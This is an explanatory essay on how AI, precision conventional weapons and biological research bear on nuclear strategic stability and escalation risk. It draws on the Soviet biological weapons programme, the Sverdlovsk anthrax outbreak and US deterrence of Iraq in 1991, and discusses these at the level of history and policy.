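# Managing nuclear, biological and precision-strike risks together: how AI affects arms races and escalation

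## Nuclear stability and the weapons it was not designed for

Nuclear risk reduction refers to the treaties, communication links and military routines that governments use to try to prevent nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. The United States and the Soviet Union devised most of them during the Cold War, for weapons that few states owned, satellites could photograph and negotiators could count. States now also compete in fields that meet those conditions only partly or not at all, including conventional missiles and drones accurate enough to threaten nuclear forces, and biological research that can serve medicine or war. Artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up developments in both fields. A state that feels exposed in one field may respond in another, for instance by putting nuclear missiles on alert because it fears conventional ones.

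### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments set the standard definition of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in 1948. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the definition covered atomic explosives, weapons that spread radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any later weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these.

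The test, then, is how much harm a weapon does. A cruise missile with a conventional warhead falls far short of it, since it may destroy only one hangar. But if that hangar holds a nuclear bomber, the owner has still lost a nuclear weapon. Early in the Cold War, only a nuclear first strike could plausibly have disarmed a nuclear power. By 2013, according to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), potential adversaries of the United States had begun to worry that accurate conventional missiles could destroy their nuclear forces before launch, and that missile defences would intercept the few that survived. Acton adds that this worry matters whether or not it is technically justified, because governments act on what they believe.

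A second weakness of the WMD label is that it groups unlike weapons together. Gregory Koblentz (2009), a scholar of biological weapons, complained on the book website Rorotoko that terms such as "WMD" and "chem-bio" had hidden important differences. Biological weapons consist of living organisms or derive from them. Pathogens multiply inside a host, so an attacker needs only a small amount, and the large number of possible agents makes defense very difficult.

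### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence by retaliation means convincing an opponent that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. By this reasoning, Moscow would not bomb New York because American missiles would then destroy Moscow. The threat works only if the missiles survive the first strike. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack is called second-strike capability, and the usual example is a missile submarine hidden in the ocean. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* says that when the superpowers began negotiating limits on their forces in 1969, the accepted benchmark was that each side should be able to suffer a large-scale nuclear attack and still reply with overwhelming destruction.

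Counterforce targeting works against nuclear stability. It means aiming at an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. An American warhead assigned to a missile silo in Siberia, for example, has a counterforce mission. A government with enough such warheads aimed at its silos has to ask whether it could still retaliate after an attack, and whether it should launch before its weapons are destroyed.

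In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling worked through how, in a severe crisis, the fear that the other side is about to strike can itself become a reason to strike. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by going first. Acton reports that Soviet war planning in the 1960s, an example of crisis instability, rested entirely on striking before an American attack, not least because Moscow believed that Washington planned the same thing. Arms-race stability is the corresponding peacetime condition, in which neither side gains by building more or new weapons. A state that trusts its submarines to survive, for example, has little reason to double their number.

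When that trust fails, states face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. The news helped persuade him to station missiles in Cuba, which the United States saw as a grave threat.

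Acton suggests that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In October 1969, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered a nuclear alert for fear of an imminent Soviet attack. In August 1978, the United States dispersed bombers from several bases after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its east coast. Neither episode led to war, but dispersal is risky because it can look like preparation for an attack and makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

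Critics have long found this account too mechanical. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that states do not go to war mainly because they misread each other's intention to attack. Acton agrees, but replies that Schelling never said otherwise. In Acton's account, politics brings states to the brink of war, and the vulnerability of their weapons may then decide whether they fight. Moscow and Washington adopted a similarly modest idea in a joint statement of June 1990. Troitskiy (2021) notes that the statement defined strategic stability as a lack of incentives to conduct a nuclear strike and did not commit the two sides to avoiding every conflict. The historian Francis Gavin raises a problem that a better definition will not solve. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he writes that Schelling's idea arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the 1972 arms agreements,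 yet both Schelling and the US government also wanted to use nuclear weapons for coercion, and a state that wants to coerce an opponent can benefit from that opponent's insecurity.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold that matters to at least one participant. The other side may not know that the threshold exists.

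In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a line, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British economy. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state does not expect its enemy to see an act as crossing a threshold. In 1950, as UN forces drove into North Korea, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. It did, and two more years of fighting followed. Historians long put China's threshold at the Yalu, the river on its border with North Korea, but later research in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south, which UN forces had already crossed. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which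 contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

Threats deter only deliberate escalation. Training, discipline and clear orders reduce accidents. To prevent inadvertent escalation, a government has to explain where its thresholds lie, but it often has good reason not to, since asking an enemy to spare certain radars reveals which ones matter. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that NATO, fighting a purely conventional war, would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines, and that Soviet leaders might then fear a nuclear first strike and use their own nuclear weapons while they still could. RAND remarks that an American academic could easily publish this, but no Soviet leader could have admitted it. Such misreadings are even more likely where nuclear and conventional forces share bases or command systems, which strategists call entanglement.

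Some scholars think that the field worries too much about blunders. According to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, few wars have been truly inadvertent, in the sense of breaking out without policymakers' authorization. That seems right even in the Korean case, where Mao's government deliberately authorized its intervention. Washington failed to foresee that its own advance would lead Beijing to that decision. Posen's scenario also ends with a decision by leaders, who hold a false belief about what the enemy is doing.

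### The tools of nuclear risk reduction

Governments disagree about what counts as risk reduction. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a compendium from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, sorts proposals into eight categories, from disarmament to public education. It draws on more than a hundred official documents, mostly from 2015 to 2024. Some states without nuclear weapons suspect that risk reduction distracts from disarmament. China has argued that preventing crises should come before managing them.

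Five tools do most of the work, and each depends on something about the weapon itself.

| Tool | Nuclear example | What it takes for granted about the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Caps on deployed warheads and launchers | It comes in units that someone can count and that take years to build, and a few states own nearly all of them |
| Verification | On-site inspections of missile bases | It is visible and looks different from civilian equipment |
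| Notifications | A day's warning before a ballistic missile launch | The other side will see the event and might misread it |
| Hotlines | The Washington–Moscow link of 1963 | Each leader knows whose action needs explaining, and only a few leaders need a line |
| Declaratory policy | The statement that a nuclear war must never be fought | Everyone can tell that someone has used it, and who |

The agreements behind the table are specific. Opatowski describes a 1988 US–Soviet agreement under which each side tells the other at least 24 hours before a ballistic missile launch and names the launch and impact areas. A 1989 agreement requires 14 days' notice of major strategic exercises. Risk reduction centres in Moscow and Washington handle the messages. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended launch notification to a much larger group, now 138 states. Even nuclear weapons do not fully fit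 the assumptions, because shorter-range warheads are small and easy to hide, and some states are still asking for a way to verify them.

Biological weapons fit the nuclear model far worse. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) attributes much of the difficulty to secrecy, which hinders verification, complicates threat assessment and weakens deterrence, since a state cannot easily deter an opponent with an arsenal it denies having. Weapons work also uses much of the same equipment, materials and knowledge as biomedical research and biological defence, so a fermenter is weak evidence of a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no inspection system.

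Attribution, which means establishing whether an attack took place and who carried it out, may be the worst gap. A hotline is little help if a president doesn't know whether there is an attacker to call. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, nobody could expect to hit the United States with a nuclear weapon and get away with it. A biological agent with a long incubation period might offer that chance. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that a natural outbreak could also be mistaken for an attack, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

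Precision weapons are the opposite case. They are physical objects that an inspector could count, and the victim can often work out who fired. But dozens of states own them and use them in ordinary wars, and a missile bought to destroy bridges can also reach a bomber base. An army that depends on surprise also will not give a day's notice of its strikes.

### The argument of Trinkunas and Lin

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that AI, cyberweapons, space systems and advanced conventional missiles put strategic stability in doubt. Strategic stability in the classic sense exists when rivals deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

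Some of these technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, above all crippling an enemy's ability to retaliate. Sensors cover wide areas, AI processes their data, and precision weapons hit a mobile launcher before it moves. The attacker's political calculation may matter as much as the hardware. A government might expect its victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the victim had lost much of its nuclear force. The potential victim can anticipate this reasoning and prepare for it, but the preparations Trinkunas and Lin list all make a mistake more dangerous: launching on warning, lowering the threshold for nuclear use, or giving field commanders authority to fire in case they lose contact with the capital.

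The technologies also spread to more states, whereas the classic theory dealt with two. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has struck Russian oil facilities with long-range drones and much of the Black Sea Fleet with sea drones, and Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter it. Trinkunas and Lin see a benefit in this, since a state that can defend itself this way may feel less need for its own nuclear weapons. But for two nuclear powers trying to judge each other's intentions, a third party with long-range weapons is another source of alarming events.

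Faster weapons and heavier flows of data leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and people short of time fall back on mental shortcuts. Trust in a new system also tends to swing between unreasonable doubt and overconfidence. Nuclear crises are particularly difficult for AI because there have been so few of them, so developers may have to train systems on simulations and war games. Trinkunas and Lin retell a story from the Cuban missile crisis in which a bear at the perimeter of a base in Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of a war, and an officer recognized the mistake in the short time before nuclear-armed interceptors would have taken off.

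Trinkunas and Lin provide much of the evidence against their own pessimism. The war in Ukraine has featured hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and deep strikes into Russia, and none of it has led to nuclear escalation. Several of the new weapons have performed differently from prewar predictions. A state can feed false data to an enemy's sensors to hide its launchers, and a leader with accurate conventional missiles has a non-nuclear option. Trinkunas and Lin say only that mobile missiles and submarines may face "some additional risk". The claim about disarming strikes therefore rests mostly on what a state might one day attempt. The claim about fear has stronger support, because governments were already citing conventional weapons as a danger to their nuclear forces when Acton wrote in 2013, well before AI could do much to help find a target.

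### Two uses of AI and several arms races

AI contributes to these competitions in two main ways. Armed forces use it to find and strike targets, by picking out vehicles, launchers or bunkers from more imagery and signals than human analysts could review, which brings conventional weapons closer to threatening nuclear forces. Scientists use it in biological research, from predicting protein shapes to designing experiments, and some of the same help would be useful to a weapons programme. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI was reducing the talent, materials and time needed to create a potent threat. They did not think it yet let small groups endanger a whole society, but they cautioned that this might be true only of the technology at the time.

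Several such races may be harder to manage than one, beyond the extra work, partly because moves in one affect the others. A government that disperses its nuclear missiles because it fears conventional strikes makes an accident more likely, and an unexplained epidemic in its army that week would look much more suspicious than it would in a quiet year. Another reason may be that institutions handle these risks separately. In the essay *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, Wan, the director of the WMD programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that multilateral talks on nuclear, cyber and space matters proceed with little contact between the people involved. Wan also wants future nuclear arms control to take account of precision weapons, because they are closing the gap between conventional and nuclear war.

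Bargaining also gets harder, because a cap on launchers does not reassure a country if weapons outside the cap can destroy those launchers. Acton records that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was already saying before 2013 that there would be no further nuclear cuts until the two sides had dealt with everything that affected strategic stability, including missile defences and non-nuclear strategic weapons. He may have meant it, or he may have wanted a respectable reason to refuse.

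## The Soviet biological weapons programme during nuclear arms control

In the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union signed two sets of arms agreements within seven weeks. The nuclear agreements capped missiles and missile defences, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders had already approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme, which continued through two decades of nuclear negotiation.

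### The American renunciation and the treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. His reason, given in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), was their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He confined future work to defence, such as immunization, and backed a British draft treaty. For chemical weapons, he promised only not to use them first. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the decision came just as the American programme had reached fruition after 25 years. Washington extended the ban to toxins in February 1970 and destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

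Negotiators had always handled biological and chemical weapons together before Britain proposed a separate biological treaty, which Moscow opposed until 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two superpowers then settled the final text between them and dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. In practice, a government could now run a secret laboratory and, if questioned, describe the work as defensive.

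### A hidden expansion

The Soviet programme began in 1928 but was in poor shape by the late 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Leitenberg conducted with former weapons scientists. One insider claimed that the programme was producing so little that the military command considered closing it. Most of the defence ministry's top officials thought that nuclear weapons had made it unimportant. Soviet biology had also not recovered after Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics and imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

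The Soviet leadership rebuilt the programme around genetic engineering instead of closing it. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which was ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but reported to a new directorate of the General Staff. Ken Alibek was its first deputy chief from 1988 until he left for the West in 1992. His book *Biohazard* describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across the whole programme, which Biopreparat shared with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight were standby plants, which would begin production only if the leadership expected a major war with the United States.

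Because the treaty made its biological weapons programme illegal, the Soviet government classified it more highly than its nuclear programme. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about strategy and weapons. According to Zilinskas, the two resulting volumes do not contain the words "biology" or "biological".

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Spores had escaped from a military plant, Compound 19, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. Outsiders took more than a decade to establish even that the spores had come from the plant.

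Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the affair through declassified American records. The first public report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, with few details and an estimate of thousands dead. US analysts went back to their satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. Moscow replied that people had eaten tainted meat, and the state news agency TASS accused Washington of using the story to spur the arms race.

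The Soviet explanation, that tainted meat had caused the outbreak, was plausible. Anthrax was endemic to the area, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time advocate of a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. It did not convince him, because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had some reason for caution, since investigators never substantiated another American accusation from those years, that Soviet allies had used a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

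After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all had been within a narrow plume running southeast from Compound 19. Meselson published the result in 1994 and accepted that the spores came from the military site. He still thought the release was small enough for defensive research to explain, but US intelligence analysts and Alibek disagreed.

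US satellites recorded the emergency response to the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. But for thirteen years the United States could not prove that the anthrax came from a weapons plant rather than contaminated meat.

### Defectors, protests and Yeltsin's admission

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the whole Soviet biological weapons system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes Kremlin documents from the following months. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with Washington and telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. Five days later Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said before. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

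The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May. A day later Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes from this account that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. That August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze went to meet US Secretary of State James Baker with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

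Western governments kept the dispute quiet. President George Bush did not raise it when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, some weeks after the defection. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew of the programme and denied it anyway, at a time when German reunification, food shortages and unrest in the Soviet republics had left him very weak. At the end of July 1991, he and Bush signed the START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons. The United States had not made an honest answer about the biological programme a condition of those cuts.

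Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said so publicly. He ordered the programme to stop, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts, and more defectors reported that work was continuing. In September the United States and Britain pressed Russia into a Trilateral Statement promising access to its military biological facilities.

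American and British experts had first toured parts of the complex in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Under the new arrangement, Russian negotiators argued about the terms of access from 1993 until the effort ended in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote, after 2012, the three main Defence Ministry sites were still closed to outsiders. But American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work, which gave Western governments enough access to satisfy themselves that the work was legitimate. Those laboratories were short of money and so had a reason to admit outsiders, which the military institutes apparently lacked. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

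### Fear of a rival, or a bureaucracy at work

In mandatory briefings, KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this crude, but the suspicion was plausible from their position, because Nixon had kept a defensive research programme and no treaty allowed anyone to check it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons building that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. The theory in Moscow was that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of a former army building could not disprove.

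From 1965, the FBI and the US Army made matters worse by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, Leitenberg writes, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of the year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book, which is summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they contend that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing so. It is hard to say how much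 the deception mattered. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention it, but they begin only in 1986.

At least as much evidence suggests that people inside the system wanted the programme for their own reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind. Zilinskas quotes him, perhaps apocryphally, as saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. According to Pasechnik, who heard it from friends in the Academy of Sciences, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, modelling his letter on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for a nuclear programme. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since the 1950s and needed a reason for it to survive. An American threat would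 help both men justify the programme. Soviet military intelligence, which habitually exaggerated US capabilities, could help make such a threat seem real, although Zilinskas thinks its most senior officers must have known that the American programme was over.

The nuclear competition affected the decision in two ways. First, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was negotiating with Nixon despite opposition at home. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would "string along with the capitalists for a while" and keep up massive military programmes. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may have welcomed the biological programme as proof of that commitment to military strength. If so, restraint in nuclear weapons contributed to the expansion of biological ones, but the evidence is one reported remark and some reasonable inference.

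Second, the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and would come out of an all-out nuclear war in better condition. In theory, a biological attack on the American survivors could offset this advantage. Zilinskas bases this explanation on the guesses of scientists who had no clearance to see war plans, and many of them thought that the real target was China. Leitenberg adds that none of the delivery systems the Soviet military built could reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. If the real purpose had been to attack American survivors, the planners would surely have built a system with enough range in twenty years.

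The bureaucratic account therefore explains more. The programme began, Leitenberg points out, when no other country had one, and it grew fastest after the United States, its main rival, had given up its own. Still, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov needed an argument that generals would accept, and fear of the United States was the one that worked. They might have found it harder to persuade the generals if Soviet inspectors had had free access to American laboratories.

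### The case against a biological arms race

Cross and Carus, two specialists in the history of biological weapons programmes, consider whether this could happen again, and on more than one side, in their October 2025 paper *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. They conclude that an arms race is "highly unlikely".

Cross and Carus argue that states have held back from biological weapons more because the weapons are of little use than because of any moral taboo. They think states readily sign treaties against weapons they do not much want. If biological weapons helped to win wars, they reason, armies would have used them, yet the only large-scale use on record is Japan's against China in the Second World War. France, Britain and the United States all gave up their biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons. The COVID-19 pandemic probably made contagious weapons even less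 attractive, because nobody could control their spread.

Biological weapons are also a poor deterrent, because a state that announced an arsenal would be admitting to a breach of the BWC and would gain no prestige. Only the United States and Egypt ever disclosed a programme while it was running. In 1938, decades before the treaty, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that if enemies used gas or bacteria against the Soviet Union, it was "fully prepared" to reply in kind on their soil. Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin regarded this as a gross indiscretion. Cross and Carus also reject the idea that states build biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones.

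A government in a biological arms race could not tell whether it was behind or when it had caught up. Before 1914 Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships, but large biological programmes tend to rely on standby plants and keep few finished weapons, and there is no accepted measure of their strength.

Cross and Carus find that only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with no more than ten active at once, a peak reached in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government listed Russia and North Korea as having offensive programmes, said that Iran still intended to pursue such work, and raised concerns about China. Even if all four have offensive programmes, the total is low by historical standards. Most past programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. The Soviet programme, which Cross and Carus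 call anomalous, employed tens of thousands of people over more than six decades.

Cross and Carus also doubt that the security dilemma explains much of this history. The motives behind most programmes are unknown. During the Second World War, American officials used weak intelligence about Germany to justify a programme that leading scientists were already urging on them. Russia has accused the United States and others of secret biological weapons work for the past decade, and no country seems to have started a programme in response. Cross and Carus object to what they call technological determinism, the assumption that a weapon will follow once science makes it possible. In 2025 they regarded AI's contribution as unproven. They expect small, deniable biological attacks, such as assassinations, sabotage and the infection of crops or livestock.

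### How the argument fares against the Soviet case

The count of programmes is the weakest part, because it depends on intelligence that Cross and Carus themselves describe as bad. By their account, the Allies overrated Germany's programme and had almost no idea of Japan's, and the United States grossly underestimated the Soviet one. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call Western intelligence on Soviet biological work in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". The figure of ten programmes in that decade was reached in hindsight, which is not yet possible for 2025. Overestimates occur too. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites an earlier survey by Carus of 44 countries suspected at some point since 1915 of having a programme. Of these, 23 had or probably had one, and 18 probably never did. A count is also a poor measure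 of danger because it gives Biopreparat the same weight as a team of fifty.

The paper's own evidence also weakens its argument. Cross and Carus argue that states avoid biological weapons because the weapons are of little use. They also show that influential scientists launched several programmes with only vague notions of a military purpose, and that the purpose sometimes came later. Both can be true, but if determined advisers such as Smirnov and Ovchinnikov can get a programme started without a good military reason, the lack of one offers less protection than Cross and Carus suggest.

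The points about display and measurement also apply less widely than they seem to. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff valued secrecy because it wanted to surprise its enemies. Nobody could measure the American effort, so nobody in Moscow could show that it was zero. Being unable to measure a rival's programme may discourage two sides from matching each other's efforts, but it does little to restrain a government that is competing with a programme it has imagined.

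The Soviet case does, however, support Cross and Carus's central claim. A huge violation by a nuclear superpower did not start an arms race, even among the states with the most reason to fear it. When Britain and the United States learned about the programme from Pasechnik, they protested, pressed for visits and later paid to convert weapons facilities to civilian use. There is no sign that either resumed making biological weapons.

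The remaining possibility is that biology itself has changed. In an essay in Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that new techniques make sophisticated weapons easier to develop, and that the damage done by COVID-19 may have made them more attractive. Cross and Carus infer the opposite from the same pandemic, and neither side has direct evidence of what any government concluded. In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, a paper for a competition for young biosecurity researchers, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue that the main practical deterrent was always that a pathogen could rebound on its user. If AI and synthetic biology allow more control, that deterrent weakens and the weapons become more usable. They also warn of a feedback loop, since the tools for defending against an engineered pathogen are also the tools for making one. Their argument is logically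 sound, but they do not identify a weapon that can be controlled in this way. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, also writing in Paxton's collection, maintain that the agents most likely to cause a pandemic remain too uncontrollable to serve any military purpose.

Ovchinnikov was already using new biology to argue for the weapons programme around 1970, when genetic engineering was just emerging. Leitenberg reports that after nearly twenty years of work on genetic engineering, the Soviet stockpile still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains. Today's claims about new biology may disappoint in the same way, but the Soviet leadership had already paid for dozens of facilities before it could find out whether the earlier claims were right.

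## Iraq in 1991: nuclear threats against chemical and biological attack

In January 1991, an American-led coalition was preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the previous August. Iraq secretly had biological weapons. The United States tried to stop Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons by hinting that it might respond with nuclear weapons. Strategists call this cross-category deterrence, which means threatening to answer one kind of weapon with another. Iraq did not use either kind of weapon in the war, but it is still unclear how much the hint contributed to this.

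### What Iraq had

Iraq was known to have chemical weapons because it had used them against Iran from 1983 and against its own Kurdish citizens in 1988. The US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* quotes a prewar assessment in which the CIA said it could not confirm that Iraq had biological warheads but judged it capable of making them. Iraq denied having an offensive biological programme until July 1995. It admitted to filling weapons with biological agents only that August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

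UN inspectors set out Iraq's admissions about its biological weapons in the *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had decided to acquire these weapons in 1974, and its steady effort became a crash programme because of the invasion of Kuwait. In December 1990 Iraq began filling 166 aerial bombs and 25 warheads for the Al Hussein, its longer-range version of the Soviet Scud missile. A hundred of the bombs held botulinum toxin, which paralyses its victims, and 50 held anthrax. The other 16 held aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer and would have made little difference in a battle. In early January 1991 Iraq moved the weapons to four sites, where they stayed throughout the war. The inspectors cautioned that this account rested on Iraq's own declarations.

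### The meeting in Geneva

On 9 January Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and offered him a letter from President George Bush to Saddam. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the envelope lay on the table throughout the meeting, which lasted more than six hours. Aziz studied a photocopy but refused to take the letter.

The White House published Bush's letter to Saddam three days later because a version had already leaked. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (Fitzwater, 1991) reproduces it in full. Bush warned Saddam against using chemical or biological weapons and against destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and said he would hold him responsible for terrorism against coalition members. He wrote that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for any of these acts, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

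Baker went further in person. According to Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, he told Aziz that Americans would demand vengeance for a chemical or biological attack and had the means to exact it, and that the aim of the war would then become the elimination of the Iraqi regime. In his memoirs, quoted in MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995), Baker writes that he "purposely" left the impression that such an attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation. Israel also hinted at a nuclear response. When a television interviewer asked the commander of its air force, Avihu Ben-Nun, whether Saddam might face one if he used chemical weapons, he replied, "Maybe that's what he should think about," according to a transcript from the Federation of American Scientists.

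The American hint was a bluff. By Baker's account, Bush had decided at Camp David in December that US forces would not answer a chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalls in his memoirs that commanders considered an open nuclear threat but dropped the idea because the political damage outweighed any military gain. In 2010, according to Middle East Transparent, Baker still would not say clearly that he had meant nuclear weapons, only that the warning was broad enough to include everything America possessed.

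### What Saddam told his commanders

Days after the Geneva meeting, Saddam was preparing his chemical and biological weapons. Buch and Sagan quote a recording of a mid-January conversation with his air force commander and Hussein Kamel. Saddam wanted the "germ and chemical warheads" in the hands of the right people in case he ordered an attack, and he named Riyadh, Jeddah and every Israeli city as targets. He said he would give the order only if "obliged" and in "great necessity". If he was no longer there, his commanders should take the order from the person who spoke in his place.

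Iraqi officials later told the UN inspectors that commanders also had advance authority to launch if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. The inspectors did not accept this as proof that Iraq meant only to retaliate, because some documents showed it had deployed chemical weapons in a pattern suited to a surprise attack. According to PBS (2004), Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Saddam had told commanders to use them if necessary to protect Baghdad.

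Advance authority of this kind makes it harder for an enemy to disarm a state by killing its leader, but it is also dangerous. Coalition aircraft bombed Baghdad and Iraqi communications from the first night of the war, so an officer who lost contact with the capital might have had to guess whether a nuclear weapon had destroyed it.

### Why Iraq held back

The usual explanation for why Iraq did not use its chemical and biological weapons is the nuclear threat. In 1995 Iraqi officials told the chief UN inspector that they had decided against using them after Baker's warning. Hussein Kamel told *Time* that any use would have led the major powers to reply with nuclear weapons and exterminate Iraq. The officials still in Baghdad had a motive for saying so, since they had just admitted to hiding the biological weapons and would have wanted it to seem that Iraq would never have dared to use them.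 Western governments also had a motive to believe this explanation. A French defence official, asked about Aziz's version, told a reporter, "we like that kind of testimonial."

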